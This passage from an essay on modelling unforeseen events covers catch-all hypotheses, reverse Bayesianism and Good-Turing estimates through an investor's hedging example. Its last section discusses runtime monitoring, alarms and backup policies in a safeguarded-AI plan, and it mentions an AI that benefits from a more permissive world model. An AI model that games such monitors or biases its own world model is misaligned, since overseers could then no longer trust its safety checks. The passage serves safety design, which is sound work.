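0.99 × 0.13 − 0.01*x*

which is negative once *x* exceeds about 13 million. The dealer's default alone would cost her about 50 million.

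| Highest probability of "anything else" | Loss that cancels the guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $130 million |
| 1% | $13 million |
| 5% | $2.5 million |

Nobody can know the loss in a state described only as none of the others. If the investor sets no limit on that loss, the lower expectation of hedging is minus infinity. When she compares hedging with abstaining, the unknown losses cancel if the unforeseen event costs her the same either way, as a fire in her office would. But selling insurance exposes her to events that can't affect her if she abstains, and she doesn't know how much more she could lose from them.

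The probability of the catch-all is no easier to justify. In a debate published in 1962 and transcribed in *G.A. Barnard* (2014), the statistician George Barnard pointed out that probabilities add up to one only if the list of possibilities is complete. Dennis Lindley, a Bayesian, answered that he could set aside a probability ε for other hypotheses and reason as usual with the rest. Mathematicians normally use ε for a small quantity. According to *G.A. Barnard* (2017), Barnard replied that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance" and that ε "may be anything up to 1".

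One speaker in *G.A. Barnard* (2015) thought a "something else" hypothesis would work for anyone who could say in good faith that it was rather improbable. The condition is reasonable, but someone who has overlooked something important can usually meet it, because they don't know what they have overlooked.

The philosopher Abner Shimony (1970) suggested giving catch-all hypotheses no numerical probability. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) develops this into a method. In its example, a food inspector tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ under the first hypothesis and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ under the second. It then occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test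 would be positive.

Before she thinks of the strips, the probability of her catch-all is unspecified, and so is the likelihood of the test results under it. She therefore can't calculate how probable either kitchen hypothesis is. But the unknown quantities cancel when she compares the two, and if she initially thought them equally likely, the odds are now 3.2 million to one in favour of a careless kitchen. When she thinks of the strips, she takes contamination out of the catch-all as a separate hypothesis, along with part of the catch-all's probability. Even if she initially considers contamination a hundred times less likely than a careless kitchen, the five results make it about 31 times more likely than a careless kitchen.

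Ratios like these are enough to compare two theories, but the investor needs the probabilities themselves to calculate an expected value. The method also keeps the list of possible observations fixed. The inspector's catch-all contains unknown theories about positive and negative results, but none about a strip that turns a colour missing from the chart. Likewise, a catch-all for unknown theories of stock markets would contain only theories about calm years, ordinary falls and crashes, so the default would still be missing.

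The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that the catch-all often deserves a high probability. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes his evidence from the history of science. Scientists repeatedly ruled out every rival they could think of and accepted the theory that was left, but later scientists preferred a theory that the earlier ones had not conceived.

Suppose four known theories and the catch-all "some other theory" each have a probability of 20%. If scientists rule out three of the known theories and have no evidence against the catch-all, Bayes' rule raises the fourth to only 50%. Evidence against the catch-all is hard to find because the catch-all makes no definite prediction.

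The essay objects that Stanford's histories show only that people are bad at noticing alternatives when these exist, not that alternatives exist in every field. If a theory stays unchallenged for generations while well-funded scientists try hard to replace it, people may eventually have good reason to think they have missed nothing. For someone auditing a world model, a failed search for missing states is therefore some evidence that none are missing, provided the searchers were numerous, motivated and different from one another.

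### What a partial hypothesis covers

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which describe only part of the environment, can protect a plan against some events that nobody has imagined. Suppose the investor assumes only that she never loses more than 5 million with the hedge in place. This assumption is compatible with any cause of a market crash, including a war, a software fault or something no economist has thought of. If her plan relies only on this limit, she doesn't have to list the causes.

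The dealer's default is different because it breaks the limit, so the hypothesis is false and its guarantee no longer applies. A learner with several partial hypotheses could drop this one and adopt a weaker one, such as that the loss never exceeds 51 million. But somebody must have included the weaker hypothesis beforehand, and by the time the learner switches to it, the learner has already taken the loss.

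The modeller should therefore ask how many things have to go right for a regularity to hold. "The hedge pays" requires a solvent dealer, a clear contract and a working payment system. "Someone who buys an option outright can't lose more than its price" requires much less. Such simple regularities still have exceptions, but fewer unforeseen events can break them.

### How should beliefs change when the list grows?

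In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson use the term "limited awareness" for a failure to appreciate all the relevant possibilities. On their definition, a person is aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in her decision without further evidence or reflection. Limited awareness therefore covers forgetfulness as well as ideas that nobody has had. The definition suits automated modelling because a language model trained on many accounts of failed dealers may still write a market program in which every hedge pays. This omission is much easier to fix than one for which no concept exists, and asking the model what could stop the hedge from paying might be enough.

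Their main example comes from Australia in the 1920s, where conservationists released a moth to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. A simple model of the decision has two states: the moth eats the cactus or it doesn't. This model leaves out the possibility that the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest. The moth did eradicate the cactus, but some other species that Australians introduced for pest control did harm, so a good result is weak evidence that the model was complete.

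When someone does discover a new possibility, she has to decide what to do with her old probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe the usual Bayesian maxim for learning as holding fixed whatever the new information doesn't directly affect. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a version for growing awareness in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it, for any two events *E* and *F* that the person already knew about,

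π₁(*E*)/π₁(*F*) = π₀(*E*)/π₀(*F*)

where π₀ is her probability before the discovery and π₁ her probability after it.

Suppose a modeller gives a calm year a probability of 90% and an ordinary fall 10%. She then realises that the government might cancel all insurance contracts, and gives this a probability of 2%. Reverse Bayesianism lowers the other two to 88.2% and 9.8%, which keeps their ratio at nine to one. The rule doesn't determine the 2%. When the new possibility is the dealer's default, the rule keeps the ratio of crashes to calm years but doesn't determine how often the dealer defaults in a crash, which is what the investor most needs to know.

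Keeping the old ratios is sometimes wrong. Before the food inspector thinks of the strips, her odds are 3.2 million to one against a clean kitchen. If she becomes nearly sure that the strips are contaminated, the test results are almost no evidence about the kitchen, and the odds should return to roughly even. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid a contradiction because each of their kitchen hypotheses includes the assumption that the strips work, and the ratio between those two hypotheses doesn't change. A program that stored "the kitchen is clean" as an event without that assumption and kept the old ratio would get the wrong answer.

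Steele and Stefánsson discuss counterexamples to the rule and a more restricted version of it. *Unforeseen Evidence* generalises the rule by adding a step in which the discovery can rule out some of the old possibilities. The old ratios then hold only among those that remain.

Another complication is that somebody else may choose what to reveal. A dealer who warns the investor about defaults may be selling protection against them. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) therefore applies reverse Bayesianism only to possibilities that a person still can't rule out after becoming aware of more. It also requires her to give at least some of the new possibilities a positive probability. The same caution would be sensible when the AI system proposing changes to a world model would benefit from a more permissive one.

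Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can predict that they will become aware of new possibilities without being able to predict which ones. One of their examples is solar radiation management, a proposed way to limit global warming. Even its supporters admit that scientists don't yet know what using it worldwide would do. Someone who expects a surprise has a reason to prefer plans she can reverse. The investor, for instance, might accept a lower price for a contract that she can cancel every three months.

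How much an omission matters depends partly on how broad the goal is. The investor cares about her own money over one year, and she can probably list most of what affects it. Someone who judges a policy by its effects on everybody, for all time, cares about a vast number of consequences that nobody has imagined. She can't simply assume that they cancel out, because she may have some reasons to think they favour one policy and others to think they favour its rival, with no way to weigh those reasons against each other. Some philosophers conclude that, from this impartial standpoint, she has no reason to prefer either policy. Others think she may set aside the effects she can't compare and decide on the rest. A world model with a narrow purpose mostly avoids this dispute, which is one argument for keeping it narrow.

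### Counting what has happened only once

The Good-Turing estimate is the usual method for judging from data how often to expect a surprise. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives the formula as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If a firm has recorded 100 machine failures, and eight of them are each of a kind it has seen only once, the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 8/100, or 8%.

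This works because we can treat each of the 100 failures in turn as if it were the last to happen. It would have been a new kind of failure only if none of the other 99 was of the same kind, which is true of eight of the 100. The method doesn't require a list of possible kinds, so it can give a probability for an event outside the state space.

A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new kinds will appear in a longer run. Suppose the firm has also seen five kinds of failure twice and three kinds three times. For the next ten failures, a tenth as many as it has recorded, the main terms are

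0.1 × 8 − 0.1² × 5 + 0.1³ × 3 ≈ 0.75

so it should expect a little under one new kind. Vipulanandan and colleagues report that the formula performs well until the number of new observations exceeds the number already made, after which it can become unstable. For the next 500 failures, the same three terms are 40, −125 and 375, so the answer depends mostly on the later terms.

The 8% figure is uncertain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that, for the least favourable distribution, the average squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is about 0.61/*n* with *n* observations. With 100 observations, the typical error is then about eight percentage points, as large as the estimate. Reducing it to one point would take about 6,100 observations. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction for small samples, which moves the estimate towards 50% when one-offs make up a large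 share of what the firm has seen. In their 360 experiments, the correction mainly made estimates more stable in small samples with many rare kinds.

The estimate also assumes that every observation comes independently from the same source. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on discovery with AI systems, states the result for a generator that doesn't change. If the firm replaces its machines or an attacker starts looking for weaknesses, the old failures may be of little use in predicting the next one.

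The formula also requires someone to sort failures into kinds. Suppose the investor sorts the Dow's roughly 130 years into calm years, ordinary falls and crashes. If only one year is a crash and the other kinds each include several years, the estimated chance of a new kind of year is 1/130, or 0.8%. If she describes every year in enough detail, no two are alike and the estimate is 100%. The formula therefore doesn't solve Knight's problem of classification, because its estimate depends on how she sorts the years.

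More seriously, the estimate doesn't measure how large the loss would be. The next new kind of failure could be a jammed printer or the collapse of the firm. Good-Turing can therefore suggest a probability for the investor's catch-all, "anything else", but not the loss she also needs.

In one example, Vipulanandan and colleagues put the same question to a language model 15 times. It gave six different answers, three of them only once, so the estimated probability that the next answer will be new is 3/15, or 20%. The true probability is 21%. A modeller could use the same method to decide when to stop asking a language model how a plan might fail. But the estimate measures how many more ideas the language model is likely to produce. If the language model's answers never include a default, the estimate can fall to zero while the default is still missing from the world model.

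### Protection that needs no forecast

If people can't list every event, they can still try to notice when something has gone wrong and limit the damage. Dalrymple's plan for safeguarded AI includes checking, while the system is running, whether incoming data are consistent with the world model. The check would concentrate on the claims a safety proof relies on.

With a credal set, an alarm should sound only when the data are improbable under every distribution in the set. Suppose a model allows a machine a fault rate of at most 3% per step. If the model is right, an alarm set to sound at eight or more faults in 100 steps will sound at most about 1% of the time. If an unmodelled change raises the fault rate to 10%, the alarm will sound about 79% of the time, even if nobody knows what changed.

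A wide credal set makes this kind of alarm less useful. If the modeller had allowed a fault rate of up to 10%, the alarm would have to be set at 18 faults to keep false alarms equally rare. The vacuous model is consistent with any data about its states, so it would never trigger an alarm. Widening the set protects a plan against more of the possibilities the modeller has listed, but makes a surprise harder to recognise.

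Monitoring works only if the event shows up in something people measure, early enough for them to act. The investor's dealer owes her nothing until the market crashes, so his payment record looks perfect until then. She could watch his finances instead, but only if she has already thought that he might default.

A system that raises an alarm also needs a safe way to respond. Dalrymple's plan calls for a backup policy to take over when a program can't verify that the main one is safe. The backup may do the job less well, but it should meet the safety specification in more situations. A self-driving car can often fall back on stopping, but an investor who has sold insurance can't withdraw in the middle of a crash.

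The backup also must not rely on the same mistaken assumptions as the main policy. If engineers verify both with a model in which the power never fails, a power cut may disable both. A mechanical brake is a better backup than a second complicated program because it depends on fewer assumptions.

Limiting how long a system runs reduces the chance of a surprise during any one run. If unmodelled events arrive at random, once a year on average, the probability of at least one in a given week is about 1.9%. But a firm that runs the system every week for a year has a 63% chance of meeting at least one. Weekly limits help only if people find problems between runs or if a short run can do only limited damage. They don't help with harm that begins during a run and becomes visible much later. Limits on what the system can act on can also fail, because the designers may have missed a route by which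 its effects spread.

Reserves protect against losses whatever their cause. If the investor keeps 50.3 million dollars in cash, she can survive the dealer's default without having foreseen it. However, hedging earns her at most 0.4 million a year on average, so the reserve eliminates her profit if holding it costs more than about 0.8% a year. Her losses must also have an upper limit, which they wouldn't if she had sold a call option without owning the share. The reserve must keep its value and be available at once, unlike Long-Term Capital Management's assets in 1998.

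Taleb's advice is to reduce exposure to large losses instead of trying to predict the events that cause them. The investor could sell a tenth as much insurance and buy no hedge. Her largest loss would be 5 million, as it was supposed to be with the hedge, and she wouldn't depend on a dealer to pay. But her expected profit in millions would be 0.07 − 5.07*p*, which is negative unless *p*, the probability of a crash, is below about 1.4%. At her upper limit of 5%, she would expect to lose 0.18 million. A smaller position limits the damage from an unforeseen event, but it doesn't turn a negative expectation into a positive one.

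Reducing exposure also works only if people know where they are exposed and doing less is safe. Someone who only buys options can lose no more than she paid, because her contracts cap her loss. An electricity grid operator has no such contract, and switching the grid off would itself cause great harm.
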